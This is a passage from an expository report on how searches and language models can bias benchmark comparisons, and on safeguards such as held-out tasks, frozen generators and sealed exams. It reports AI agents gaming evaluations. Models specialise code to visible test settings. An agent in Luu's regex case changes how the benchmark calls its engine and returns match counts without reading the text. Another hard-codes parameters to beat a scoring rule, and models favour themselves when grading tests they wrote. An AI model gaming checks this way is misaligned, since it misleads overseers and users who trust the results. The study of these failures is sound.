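Narrowing a claim is honest when it limits the claim to problems that a user can recognise in advance. Dening and colleagues found that neural networks for survival prediction improved with larger samples but did notably worse when the data had more variables than patients. A claim that these networks suit large samples with few variables would be useful, and a study restricted to such data would test it fairly. Pawel and colleagues could also have made an honest claim about AINET by reporting that in certain scenarios both AINET and the elastic net beat logistic regression.

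A restriction on which datasets to include can have a good reason behind it and still be dishonest. Nießl and colleagues note that a researcher could exclude datasets with fewer than 30 deaths, because they contain too little information to fit a model, or study only those datasets, because small samples are the topic of interest. Both reasons are sound, but they lead to opposite selections. To judge the restriction, a reader needs to know whether the researcher settled on it before seeing which method it would favour, and whether the conclusion mentions it.

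Choosing datasets without using the methods' scores avoids this problem, though the chosen set may not be representative. Gusev and Zaytsev chose datasets by their measurable features, such as size. This preserved the full ranking well in time series classification, but on 30 recommender-system datasets it was usually no better than choosing at random.

### What a language model changes

A person who selects from an archive can only use what is in it, which is why seven of the 13 forecasting methods could not come first on any four datasets. A language model can write new tasks. Ono and colleagues tested this on a small scale, and their search produced formulas on which the generally weaker optimiser won every comparison. The same approach seems likely to make a losing forecasting method or chatbot win on realistic-looking tasks, given how much rankings already vary between existing tasks,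 but none of these studies tested that.

Automation also increases the number of attempts. Nießl and colleagues treated 288 versions of a study as more than any honest person would try, but a program can go through that many in an afternoon if the methods run quickly. Coleman and Krishnamachari's scheduling search had already tried far more without a language model. Language models extend this kind of search to tasks that people used to write by hand, such as exam questions and programming problems. The extra attempts bring diminishing returns, though, when tasks are independent draws.

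It is also an inference that automation will make misleading comparisons more common. Selecting by hand takes effort, and a researcher who discards one unfavourable dataset after another has many chances to notice the bias. Someone who asks an AI agent for "a benchmark that shows the strengths of our method" may receive twenty finished tasks without ever seeing the 180 that the agent rejected, and could then publish a badly biased comparison in good faith.

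Finally, a language model can write a plausible reason for every task it keeps. Pawel and colleagues easily found the few excuses they needed. *The UCR Time Series Archive* expresses little doubt that its useless method could have been presented in impressive notation. These examples show that reasons are easy to find after the fact. Given what language models already write, it is safe to infer that one could supply such reasons for hundreds of tasks, but these studies did not measure whether reviewers would believe them.

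The closest evidence is the quiz topic of Fordism, on which models ranked in a different order than usual. Li and colleagues required every topic to have a widely read Wikipedia article, so a reader who checked only the topic's importance would have found nothing wrong with it.

Automation could also make selection easier to detect. After months of experiments, a researcher may not remember every abandoned comparison, but a search program can record every task it tested and every score. This record helps readers only if the researcher publishes it with the results.

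## Keeping test tasks out of the search

To estimate how the methods compare on average, researchers have to test them on tasks that the search could not influence. Model builders follow the same principle when they set data aside before training and use it only to measure the finished model.

### The procedure in order

For a comparison on generated tasks, there are six steps:

1. Write down the kind of task the claim is about, precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether a given task belongs. "Packing problems" is too loose. "Loads of 50 to 500 parcels, with weights and values like those in last year's orders" would do.
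2. Write a generator for that kind of task and freeze it before anyone has seen how the compared methods score on its tasks. Freeze the methods, their settings and the scoring rule before drawing any held-out tasks.
3. Commit publicly to the random seeds for the held-out tasks, or let a third party draw them.
4. Run the search on separate tasks.
5. Score every method on the held-out tasks once.
6. Report the result of the search and the held-out result together.

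Freezing a generator means fixing everything that affects its output. For a prompted language model, that includes the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings. A company may change a hosted model without notice, so it is safer to generate all the held-out tasks at once and store them without looking at them. The rule for rejecting faulty tasks must also be fixed, and it should not depend on how the compared methods score. Otherwise it can remove valid tasks on which the target method loses.

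A researcher can also commit to a seed by publishing a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the seed. The researcher should add random text to the seed before computing the hash, because outsiders could otherwise find a short seed by trying every possibility. The hash proves that the seed stayed the same after publication, but the researcher may have tried many seeds beforehand.

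In the running example, the target trails by 2 points on average, and measured margins on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Someone who secretly tries 1,000 seeds for a ten-task test and commits to the best one can expect a mean margin of about +4. With 100 tasks, the same search gives about −0.1, which still hides most of the deficit. Having a third party draw the seed after the freeze prevents this, as does taking the seed from a public number that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's lottery result.

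Software can enforce part of the procedure. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which AI agents improve solutions to a problem and see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, a component the agents can't change also scores each solution on that data. The system picks the solution with the best public score and reports its hidden score. The agents work in containers that don't hold the hidden data, so the separation doesn't depend on the agents following instructions.

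### Fresh tasks that keep the bias

"We tested on fresh tasks" can mean that the researchers reran the selected task with new seeds, made new tasks with a generator that the search had selected or adjusted, or drew tasks from a generator fixed independently of the search. Only the last method removes all of the bias introduced by the search.

The bag-packing example shows why. Rerunning the search's final task gives the target the same 44-point win every time.

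Now suppose the search returns a recipe for generating tasks instead. Every task has a 10 kg item worth between 100 and 120, two 5 kg items worth between 40 and 50 each, and a 1 kg item worth between 12.5 and 15. The bag still holds 10 kg. The target packs the best possible load on every task the recipe can produce. Both rivals start with the small item, which leaves no room for the heavy one, so they never score above 65. However many new tasks a reader draws from this recipe, the target will be at least 35 points ahead on each. A recipe based on a parcel firm's actual loads could easily give the opposite result.

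The 200-task example can put rough numbers on the difference. There, true margins varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose most of this variation comes from the generator's settings (a standard deviation of 4 points) and the rest from differences between tasks made with the same settings (3 points). If each of the 200 candidates has its own settings, the best one has an expected measured margin of +14, and follow-up tests would give:

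| Held-out test | What changes | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Selected task, new seeds for the methods | The methods' luck | +10 |
| New tasks with the selected settings | Luck and the details of the task | +5.5 |
| New tasks from an independently fixed generator | Luck, details and settings | −2 |

The first two tests are still useful if the claim is equally narrow, like Li and colleagues' findings about Fordism.

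A generator can favour the target method even if it was frozen before any scores existed. Someone who knows the methods well may be able to guess which problems suit each one without running anything. A generator's limits can also favour one method by accident, as the smooth-peaks generator did in Ono and colleagues' experiments. A generator is more convincing if it predates the target method, draws on real records, or was written by someone with no stake in the result.

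### Sixteen wins that failed on a hidden setting

Gallego measured how often improvements found by a search fail on a test the search never used. The tasks stayed fixed and the search changed the programs. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote programs for an Apple computer's graphics chip, covering 22 problems in scientific computing and cryptography.

Each run started from a working program. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a new version, and the test software checked its output and timed it on a few visible settings, typically three problem sizes. The loop kept the new version if it scored better than the current one. After the last round, Gallego ran the final program on one hidden setting with a different size, different arithmetic or differently distributed data.

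Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the visible settings. In 16 of those 53 runs (30%), the program was less than 5% faster or gave wrong results on the hidden setting, even though the instructions required programs that worked for general settings.

One failure involved sumcheck, a step in certain cryptographic proofs. Every visible setting used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast routine for degree 2 and left a general routine for everything else. The program ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the visible settings, but at 0.90 times on the hidden setting, which used degree 3 and different arithmetic.

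In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro sped up a lookup calculation 36.5-fold on the visible settings. Its code for a second number system contained a slightly wrong constant, but no visible setting used that code, so the error went undetected until the program gave wrong answers on the hidden test. On the same problem, GPT-5.5 used the correct constant and sped up the calculation 46-fold on the visible settings and 27-fold on the hidden one.

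Two of the failing programs gave wrong results, and two ran at about a third and a quarter of the original speed. The other twelve failures, including the sumcheck program, were milder. These programs were between 12% slower and 2% faster than the original on the hidden setting, so their users would have lost little beyond the advertised gain.

Gallego classed two of the sixteen failures as benign. Both improvements were real, but the hidden tests left little room for them to show. In one, Gemini made a number-theoretic transform 1.40 times as fast, mostly through gains at small sizes, where calculation was the bottleneck. At the larger hidden size, both the old and new programs were limited by how fast memory could deliver data, so the new one was only 1.01 times as fast. In the other, Claude's simulation of sound waves was 1.26 times as fast on the visible settings, but on the hidden one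 both versions already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit.

Three of the task descriptions mistakenly revealed the hidden setting, and some models wrote special code for it. Gallego then ran a more controlled test, repeating the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting's identity removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine final programs contained code written for the hidden setting. All four special cases disappeared with the edited descriptions.

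The clearest effect was on a transform used in post-quantum cryptography. GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the hidden setting when the task description disclosed that setting, and at 0.68 times when it didn't. Overall, seven of nine programs passed with the original descriptions and eight of nine without the disclosure, so hiding the setting did not make failures more common. With one run in each condition, these totals are too noisy to reveal a modest effect.

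GPT-5.5 wrote code for a hidden setting that the task description no longer mentioned. The setting was a 32-byte length for a cryptographic hash, which GPT-5.5 could have known from public standards. It had tuned its code equally well for the other lengths, so the program did well on the hidden test. Hiding a setting offers little protection if the setting comes from a short, well-known list.

All the experiments used a single chip, and the main results come from one run for each pairing of model and problem. When Gallego repeated three of Claude's runs, the sumcheck program again did well on the visible settings and ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the hidden one, though it had specialised differently. One of the other two wins did not recur. The 30% figure is therefore a rough rate for these problems and this kind of loop.

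### What carries over when the tasks are optimised

Gallego's advice is for people who optimise programs, and secrecy works differently in a task search. Once the methods and the held-out tasks are frozen, the actor can read every held-out task without affecting the result, because nothing it writes can enter the held-out set. Secrecy matters if someone can still adjust the target method, its prompt or its settings, because that person could fit the method to the held-out tasks, as the models did when the descriptions revealed the hidden setting.

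When the methods can still change, the held-out tasks should also be hard to guess. Two of the specialised programs had special code for grid widths that were powers of two, such as 256, so they failed on hidden grids that were 192 and 1,536 cells wide. If a size is drawn from 100,000 equally likely values, special code for 128 of them has about a 0.1% chance of applying. A program can still treat all large problems differently from all small ones, so the held-out tasks also have to span the range that the claim covers.

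Instructions are a weak safeguard in both kinds of search. The sumcheck instructions prohibited building the settings into the program in advance. The model satisfied this rule with a program that read the degree at startup and switched to the fast routine if the degree was 2. Likewise, asking an actor for "representative" tasks does little good if the loop keeps the ones with the largest margins.

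Reading the output can't replace a held-out test either. One of Claude's programs ran at 0.34 times the original speed on the hidden setting, although it contained no special case for an inspector to find. Its fast multiplication routine needed too much working memory when the hidden setting used it many more times. Bias in a suite of tasks can be just as hard to spot by reading, since each task may be reasonable by itself.

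Gallego also recommends measuring performance, not just correctness, on the hidden setting, because most of the specialised programs gave correct answers there but were slow. Someone running a task search likewise has to measure the margin on the held-out tasks as well as check them for errors. If the margin shrinks, it is worth finding out why, because all the methods may be scoring close to 100 on those tasks, leaving little room for a difference, as in Gallego's two benign cases.

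### A regex engine that seemed to win

*The benchmarkpocalypse* (Luu, 2026) describes a case in which a held-out test revealed one problem but not another. Luu had an AI agent spend a month building a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. Luu told the agent not to overfit to the benchmark but barely supervised it. By the end, on a broad benchmark suite called rebar, the engine appeared to be 1.4 times as fast as the Rust language's regex library, which is itself very fast.

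Luu then tried the engine on the benchmarks for ripgrep, a text-search tool. Some cases took too long to be worth waiting for, and on the rest the engine was ten times slower than the Rust library. Next, Luu told the agent that its work would be judged on a held-out benchmark. After more development, the engine was about 2.4 times slower than the library on the ripgrep benchmarks, and four times slower on the ones that Luu thought mattered most.

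The warning may have made the difference, since the earlier instruction not to overfit had achieved little. But the agent also had more time to work, and there was no parallel run without the warning. Luu has not tried enough examples to know whether the trick works in general.

Before publishing, Luu found that the original lead was false. The agent had changed how the benchmarks called its engine, which allowed shortcuts that the real rebar suite does not. With that corrected, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library on rebar. After the agent worked for a few more hours, the engine appeared to be 1.28 times faster, but another brief inspection found more cheating. In one case, the engine reported the number of matches without looking at the text. With the cheating removed, it was 1.4 times slower, and after another night of unsupervised work it was "allegedly" 1.5 times faster.

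Luu planned to spend about half an hour on the post and warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The two benchmark suites also test somewhat different uses, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap between them. Even so, the case shows that a held-out test doesn't make a comparison valid if the measurements are wrong.

Ganesan reached a similar conclusion after agents exploited faulty scoring rules in four incidents. In one, the task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent lowered its parameter count to one by rewriting four of the other parameters as constants in the code. Ganesan credits hidden data and careful testing of the scoring programs with stopping such tricks, but warns that the hidden tests were only as reliable as those programs.

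### What it costs to set tasks aside

Some researchers use the same tasks for the search and the final score because they have so few. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) searched for better harnesses, the code that gives a language model its instructions, tools and memory. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. It used all 89 both to guide the search and to score the selected harness.

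They took this practice and the argument for it from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues say that the benchmark is so small and expensive that a separate split would materially weaken the search signal. They call the exercise a "discovery problem", where the goal is to find a harness that does well on this benchmark. To check for overfitting, they read the harnesses and searched them for text copied from specific tasks.

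The argument is reasonable for a claim about those 89 tasks, but it doesn't support a claim about other command-line work. Even the score on the 89 tasks can be partly luck. In the most thorough search by Miyai and colleagues, ten candidate harnesses each attempted every task once, and the best score was reported. If every candidate had a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, the best of ten equally good harnesses would score about 4 points above their average. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the selected harness solved 62.9% of the tasks, compared with 52.8% for the better of two starting harnesses. That much luck would explain less than half of the 10.1-point gain, but readers can't tell how much of the rest would carry over to new tasks.

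Miyai and colleagues' main result also weakens the case against a split. Their method tested each candidate on only 18 tasks, with a new selection every round, and the chosen harness still solved 61.8%. The search therefore didn't need all 89 tasks in each round. But it drew from all 89 over time, so the experiment doesn't show that a smaller pool would have worked as well.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that the same benchmark can be split. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the results and 34 for the final test, with a different search method and three other models. On the 34 held-out tasks, the starting harness and the evolved ones both averaged 63.2%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overfitting.

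That may be too strong. In their experiment without a split, the average success rate on a single attempt rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. One task out of 34 counts for almost 3 points, so a test of this size could easily miss an equally small improvement on new tasks. The result is consistent with overfitting, but also with a search that barely improved the harness. Their experiment shows that a split is feasible and that a small held-out set gives imprecise results.

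A final test can be inexpensive. Miyai and colleagues' full search with GPT-5.6 Luna cost $117 for 890 attempts. At that average price, running an old and a new harness once each on 34 held-out tasks would cost about $9. The bigger drawback of holding out those 34 tasks is that they can no longer guide the search.

Generated tasks avoid this shortage because a generator can make as many as needed. The remaining cost is running the methods on them. In the earlier example of three agents, 100 held-out tasks would add $1,500 to the $3,000 search.

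Running more tasks improves an estimate of the family average more than repeating each task does. In the running example, measuring the margin five times on each of 100 held-out tasks gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. Measuring it once on each of 500 tasks takes the same number of measurements and gives a standard error of about 0.26 points.

### Sealed exams and openness

Keeping the held-out tasks secret until the methods are final prevents developers from preparing for them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes making the secrecy temporary. Organisers would invite contributions, select a set of problems, and publish a hash of the encrypted files. Developers would submit their models before seeing even the types of problem. The organisers would run every model with the same software, then release the problems and the scoring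 code.

This would combine advantages that existing formats usually offer separately. Anyone can inspect an open benchmark, but developers can also tune their models to it. Keeping a benchmark permanently closed makes tuning harder, but the public then has to trust its owner. Shared tasks, which are competitions common in language research, usually hide the answers but announce the kind of problem well in advance.

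A sealed exam would still depend heavily on its organisers, because the hash would show that nobody changed the problems after sealing them, but not how the organisers chose them. A committee could search for tasks that favour one model, seal them and follow every later step correctly. Cruz and Aji would bar people who contribute problems from entering models in the same round, or at least keep the two roles strictly apart. The organisers should also publish the problems they rejected and any model scores they saw while choosing.

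The suggested pilot would have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 examples each. Thousands of examples would make the score on each task precise, but the overall ranking would still depend on so few tasks. Cruz and Aji acknowledge this risk and recommend reporting each task separately. They also point out that organisers have less control over a model that runs on its owner's computers, because the owner could change it or give it undisclosed tools. They have not yet run a pilot, so nobody knows whether enough people would contribute good problems or developers would take part.

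For most comparisons on generated tasks, a smaller version would be enough. The researchers could publish the generator's code and the frozen methods, then ask an outsider to draw the seed. Readers could inspect the generator from the start, but the tasks would stay unknown until the test. If developers can still adjust their methods after publication, they could tune them to a public generator, so a sealed one is safer.

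### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A held-out set loses its value when researchers respond to its results by changing the target method, weakening a rival's settings or rewriting the claim, and then test on the same tasks again. Scoring unchanged methods on it again does no harm.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good versions of the target on the same 100 held-out tasks and reports the best. If the errors in their mean margins are independent, each with the running example's standard error of 0.58 points, the best version will look about 1.1 points better than it is, which would hide more than half of the target's 2-point deficit. The real effect would often be smaller because versions of one method usually succeed and fail on similar tasks. The effect grows with the number of versions and the detail of the feedback, in line with the square-root bound described earlier.

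Narrowing the claim has a similar effect. If the researcher divides the 100 tasks into ten groups of ten and reports only the best group, that group's expected mean margin is about +0.8, even when the target is 2 points worse in every group. A claim about the best group might be true, but testing it would require new tasks.

The text-classification experiments by Miyai and colleagues, which did have a separate test set, provide some evidence of this effect. A search that judged every candidate on the same 20% of the validation examples selected harnesses that averaged 47.2% on the test set. When the search drew a new random 20% each round, the average was 48.2%. Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, though there were only three runs of each search.

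Test tasks stay useful for longer when organisers reveal less about them. Organisers can limit the number of submissions, or tell developers only whether a method passed. They can also draw new tasks for every test, which is easy with a generator. Cruz and Aji suggest keeping a small bank of unreleased problems, since each exam's questions become public afterwards and may end up in the training data of later models.

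New seeds stop helping once developers have tuned their methods to the generator. They may have learned which sizes it produces most often and which structures it never produces, and every new task will follow the same patterns. Someone then has to write a new generator and freeze it before seeing any scores.

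## Checking validity, spreading the tasks and searching for every method

Evaluating on held-out tasks stops a search from choosing the test tasks, but some of those tasks may still be unsolvable or wrongly scored. Such faults mostly add noise to an ordinary benchmark, but a search for tasks with large margins between methods can also select for them.

### Checking that a task is valid

A task is valid for a comparison if it can be solved, uses what it is described as using, resembles the problems the claim is about, and has a scoring program that marks answers correctly.

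Solvability is hard to check when a task is too difficult for current methods. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, generated customer-service tasks in which an AI agent uses software tools, for example to change a flight booking. Each task comes with a sequence of tool calls that produces the right result. Running that sequence shows that the result is possible, but not that the customer's instructions give an agent enough information to reach it. So a separate agent attempts the task with the correct tool calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some details removed. If it succeeds, the task is very probably solvable, even if no agent can yet solve it without help.

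von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, had language models generate programming tasks together with the tests that score them. The tasks are to write the server side of a web application, and the tests include exploits, which are small programs that attack the application to see whether it is secure. To check an exploit, a model takes an application and makes a second version by adding or repairing the security hole. It works from a written description of the hole and does not see the exploit's code. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the insecure version and fails against the secure one.

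The researchers ran this system on the 28 applications in BaxBench, an existing benchmark with tests written by experts. They read all 71 resulting exploits and found one unsound. They excluded attacks that exhaust a server's resources from their main results because these were often spurious in both the generated and the expert-written tests.

The generated and expert-written tests agreed on whether an application worked for 80.9% of programs. Some of the sharpest disagreements came from the experts' mistakes. One expert wrote a test of how long each frame of an animation lasted but confused seconds with milliseconds. Almost every program failed it, and the few that passed had set the wrong duration. A search for tasks that favour a model prone to setting the wrong duration would have kept this test.

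The choice of solver for a validity check can also bias the comparison. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the valid tasks, independently of each other, and each would solve the same tasks if run again. If the check keeps only tasks that the first model solved, that model will score 100% on them and the second will score 60%. If the check keeps tasks that either model solved, both will score 71%.

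The third condition catches tasks that are simpler than they look, like the genetic-programming formulas from Ono and colleagues that left out most of their five variables. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) searched for problems that take a solver as long as possible, then checked for similar defects. For logic formulas with 200 true-or-false variables, it confirmed that every variable occurred and no clause was repeated, so the formulas were not slow to solve merely because they were malformed.

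A task can pass all these checks and still be unrepresentative. *SHELF* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gill and colleagues had a model write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new questions were valid under the original guidelines, but they were easier for models than the ones people had written.

### Scoring tasks on resemblance and separation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Benchmark*, made resemblance part of the search objective. Their system, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has a language model write functions for testing optimisation algorithms. It gives each function two scores. The first is

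similarity = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²),

where d is the distance between the new function and the nearest problem in a target family, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The distance is measured between lists of 16 numbers, which a neural network computes to summarise the shape of each function. A perfect match scores 1, and a function at distance σ scores 0.5.

The second score measures how well a function separates ten algorithms. Each algorithm runs ten times, the system rescales all the results to run from 0 to 1, and the score is the standard deviation of the ten algorithms' averages. The score is 0.3 if one algorithm averages 1 and the other nine average 0, and 0.5 if five average 1 and five average 0. It doesn't depend on which algorithms do well, so searching for high scores does not in itself favour any one of them. But rescaling, like ranking, removes the original size of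 the differences, so tiny but consistent ones can produce a high score.

The two scores can conflict. In one series of revisions, the model made a function less symmetric, which separated the algorithms better but made the function much less similar to the target family. The model then restored the symmetry and added a valley, whose strength it later reduced from 0.9 to 0.2. The search returns every function that no other function beats on both scores.

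Wang and colleagues then measured how closely the ten algorithms' performance on each set of functions matched their performance on realistic problems, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Functions used as the benchmark | Planning drone flights | Tuning machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hand-written collection | 0.003 | 0.694 |
| Evolved to resemble the standard collection | 0.396 | 0.702 |
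| Evolved to resemble the realistic problems | 0.453 | 0.761 |

The last row has the best results, but most of the gain on drone flights had already appeared in functions that were not designed to resemble them. Aiming at the right family added only 0.057. The measure is also hard to interpret because it uses a Wasserstein distance, which in its usual form compares two sets of values without regard to which algorithm each value belongs to. A rank correlation would have been clearer. Since the same ten algorithms shaped the functions, the results may not extend to other algorithms.

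This approach removes the bias from the search objective, but someone promoting one of the ten algorithms could still publish only the functions on which it does best.

### Spreading the tasks out

A language model asked for many tasks often writes near-copies of the same one. Wang and colleagues found that their model produced very similar functions unless the prompt told it to vary them, so each time they suggested one of seven construction techniques, chosen at random. A diversity filter instead rejects tasks that are too similar to others after they have been generated.

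The filter needs a measure of similarity. For written tasks, this is often the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For functions, it can be the distance between landscape features, such as the number of peaks.

Keren and colleagues selected their customer-service tasks by the sequence of tools needed to solve them. They generated 2,000 sequences and grouped them into 50 or 114 clusters, one for each task they wanted. From each cluster they kept the medoid, the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others in the cluster. The distance is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another, except that swapping two tools that do similar jobs counts for less. They chose the medoids before writing the tasks, so no agent's score could affect the choice. The finished benchmark had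 more than twice as many distinct tool combinations as the one it extends.

A novelty archive works during the search instead. In *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks*, Mizuta, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) generated landscapes with many peaks and described each by its number of peaks and the share of them that lead towards the highest one. A landscape's novelty is its average distance, in these features, from its 15 nearest neighbours among the current landscapes and those in the archive. The most novel landscapes become the parents of the next round. Any new landscape whose novelty exceeds a threshold joins the archive, which makes similar landscapes less novel later on. After about 10,000 landscapes, this method had covered more of the possible feature combinations than random sampling. It did not use the performance of optimisation algorithms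 to select landscapes.

A diverse set of tasks can still be a biased one. Take the running example of 200 tasks, with an average margin of −2 points, a standard deviation of 5 points between tasks and noise of 3 points. Suppose the tasks fall into ten clusters of 20 that are unrelated to the margin, such as packing problems with different cover stories. The largest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best task in each cluster has an expected measured margin of

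−2 + 1.87 × 5.83 ≈ +8.9.

As before, 25/34 of the increase is a real advantage on the selected tasks, which gives an expected true margin of about +6.0.

| How the ten tasks are chosen | Average margin as reported | Average with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best of all 200 | +9.9 | +6.7 |
| Best task in each cluster | +8.9 | +6.0 |
| Random task in each cluster | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The filter removes only about one point of the inflation. A paper could truthfully describe the ten tasks as covering ten different kinds of problem, even though the target method is worse on average in every cluster. Choosing a random task from each cluster removes the bias, though with only ten tasks the average would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The medoid would work as well as a random task here, because the clusters and the distances within them are unrelated to the margin.

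A single system can also combine diverse generation with selection by score. In *Evolving Parallel Algorithm Portfolios via Potential-Aware Instance Generation with LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write varied programs for altering routing problems, to reach more kinds of problem. The system then kept the highest-scoring problems from everything those programs produced. This is reasonable because the problems are used to train new algorithms, but a benchmark built the same way would be both varied and heavily selected.

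### When a diversity filter helps

A filter reduces the bias more when its clusters are related to the margin, because the search can no longer fill the suite with tasks from the few clusters that suit the target best. Suppose the standard deviation of 5 points between tasks comes from a standard deviation of 4 points between clusters and 3 points within them. Keeping the best task from each cluster then gives a reported margin of about +5.9 and a true margin of +2.0. If all the tasks in a cluster had the same true margin, the selected tasks would have a true average of −2, although lucky seeds would still raise the reported margin to +3.6.

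Some features of a task can predict how well an algorithm will perform on it. Mizuta and colleagues predicted the success rates of two optimisation algorithms from landscape features, and the predictions accounted for 64% to 94% of the variation. But someone who knows which features suit an algorithm can also use them to choose favourable tasks without running it.

Embeddings may be less useful because wording often has little to do with which method wins. In the bag-packing example, raising one item's value from 60 to 110 changed J from −2 to +44, although the two versions would read almost identically. A filter based on wording would probably treat them as duplicates, and if it kept the one with the larger margin, it would add to the bias. The filter might also count the same problem told with suitcases and with delivery vans as two different tasks, even though both would give the same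 margin.

Filtering also gives a more honest idea of how much evidence there is. With 100 random tasks spread evenly over ten clusters, and the same 4 points of variation between clusters, the standard error of the mean margin is

√(16/10 + 18/100) ≈ 1.3 points,

where 18 is the variance within clusters plus the noise. The usual formula, which treats all 100 tasks as unrelated, gives 0.58. A hundred variations on ten ideas are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate ideas, and grouping the tasks makes this visible.

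A filter that rejects close variations can also slow down a learning actor by limiting how far the actor can build on its best task.

Keeping one task per cluster changes what the average means, because every cluster then counts equally. If 90% of a firm's real loads belong to one cluster, that cluster should have 90% of the weight in a claim about the firm's loads.

### Giving every method its own search

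Another safeguard is to run the same search for every method. Each search uses the same actor, prompt, validity checks, number of tasks and stopping rule, and only the target changes. The researchers then use new seeds to score every method on every task that any search kept, and publish the full table, with a row for each search and a column for each method.

In the running example, the best of 200 tasks for the target has an expected reported margin of +14. A search for tasks that favour the rival starts from an average of +2 instead of −2, so its best task has an expected margin of +18. Readers who see both results learn that each method wins easily on some tasks, and they have no reason to take the +14 as proof of general superiority. Coleman and Krishnamachari's pairwise table of scheduling algorithms similarly includes searches in both directions for every pair.

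Fravel and colleagues propose a related practice for papers on exact solvers. Alongside the usual benchmarks, each paper would report the hardest instances for its own solver that a search with a fixed budget can find. Their search uses ordinary optimisation algorithms instead of a language model to adjust the numbers that define an instance, aiming to make the solver run for as long as possible.

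They tested the idea on four well-studied problems so they could compare the results with established collections of hard instances. The table shows solving times in seconds. For the last three problems, the searches used some or all of seeds 1 to 7 to choose instances, and seeds 8 to 30 were new.

| Problem | Found by search, seeds 1–7 | Same instance, seeds 8–30 | Hardest random instance |
|---|---|---|---|
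| Logic formula with 200 variables | 12.0 (no seeds) | – | 0.47 |
| Shortest round trip of 20 cities | 13.5 | 7.99 | 0.85 |
| Round trip through a 20-point network | 1.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Scheduling 10 jobs on 5 machines | 238.6 | 235.3 | 4.50 |

The random instances came from at least as many draws as a single search made, so a solver tested only on random instances could look far more dependable than it is. The 20-city instance also took the solver more than three times as long on new seeds as the hardest of the 58 classic instances tested, which has 229 cities. Some hand-designed instances were even harder.

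New seeds sometimes removed most of the effect. One 20-city instance took 9.97 seconds to solve with the seeds used in the search but 1.31 seconds with new ones. Fravel and colleagues therefore recommend that papers report times on new seeds for any solver that uses randomness.

An instance that is hard for one solver can be easy for another. For schedules with six jobs and four machines, they ran separate searches against two solvers, CP-SAT and CP Optimizer, and timed both solvers on each result:

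| Instance found by searching against | CP-SAT | CP Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| CP-SAT | 18.2 s | 0.33 s |
| CP Optimizer | 0.78 s | 0.54 s |

A paper that showed only the first row could present CP Optimizer as 55 times as fast. The second row makes that claim look extreme, although CP Optimizer is still ahead. CP-SAT did worse even though the search against it was much smaller, with two runs of 15,000 evaluations compared with five runs of 100,000 against CP Optimizer. But each search maximised one solver's running time and ignored the other's, so both could easily have missed instances on which CP-SAT is faster.

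### What equal search cannot settle

"The same budget" needs a definition, because it can mean the same number of tasks tested or the same computing time. A search that finds slow tasks uses more computing time if the number of tasks is fixed, and tests fewer tasks if the time is fixed. Fravel and colleagues matched the number of evaluations and acknowledge that this gave their guided searches more computing time than the random ones.

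Equal budgets also don't guarantee equally effective searches. Different optimisation algorithms did best on different ways of encoding an instance, and an actor may likewise be better at writing tasks for one method than for another. Fravel and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how badly a solver can do. The same limitation applies here, because a better search might find a favourable task for a method even if an earlier search found none.

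The cost grows with the number of methods. In the earlier example, a search over 200 tasks with three agents cost $3,000, so running one search for each agent would cost $9,000. Fravel and colleagues estimate that the reduced version of their procedure takes a few hundred to a few thousand hours of processor time per problem.

The more basic limit is that equal search does not measure how common each kind of task is. Suppose method A beats method B by 40 points on 5% of the tasks people have, and loses by 5 points on the other 95%. A's average margin is

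0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 5 = −2.75 points.

If we searched equally hard for tasks that favour each method, we would report +40 as A's best result and +5 as B's. A would look much stronger, although B is better on average. To find out which method suits most users, we need a sample of real tasks or a fixed generator based on them.

If no such sample exists, researchers can still report the break-even point. With these margins, A is better on average when tasks of the first kind make up more than one-ninth of the total. A user who knows that about a quarter of their tasks are of that kind can choose A with some confidence.

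### Models that write their own tests

When the methods being compared are language models, one of them may also be the actor, and it might write tasks that suit itself even if nobody asks it to.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation. Each model wrote texts in four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first.

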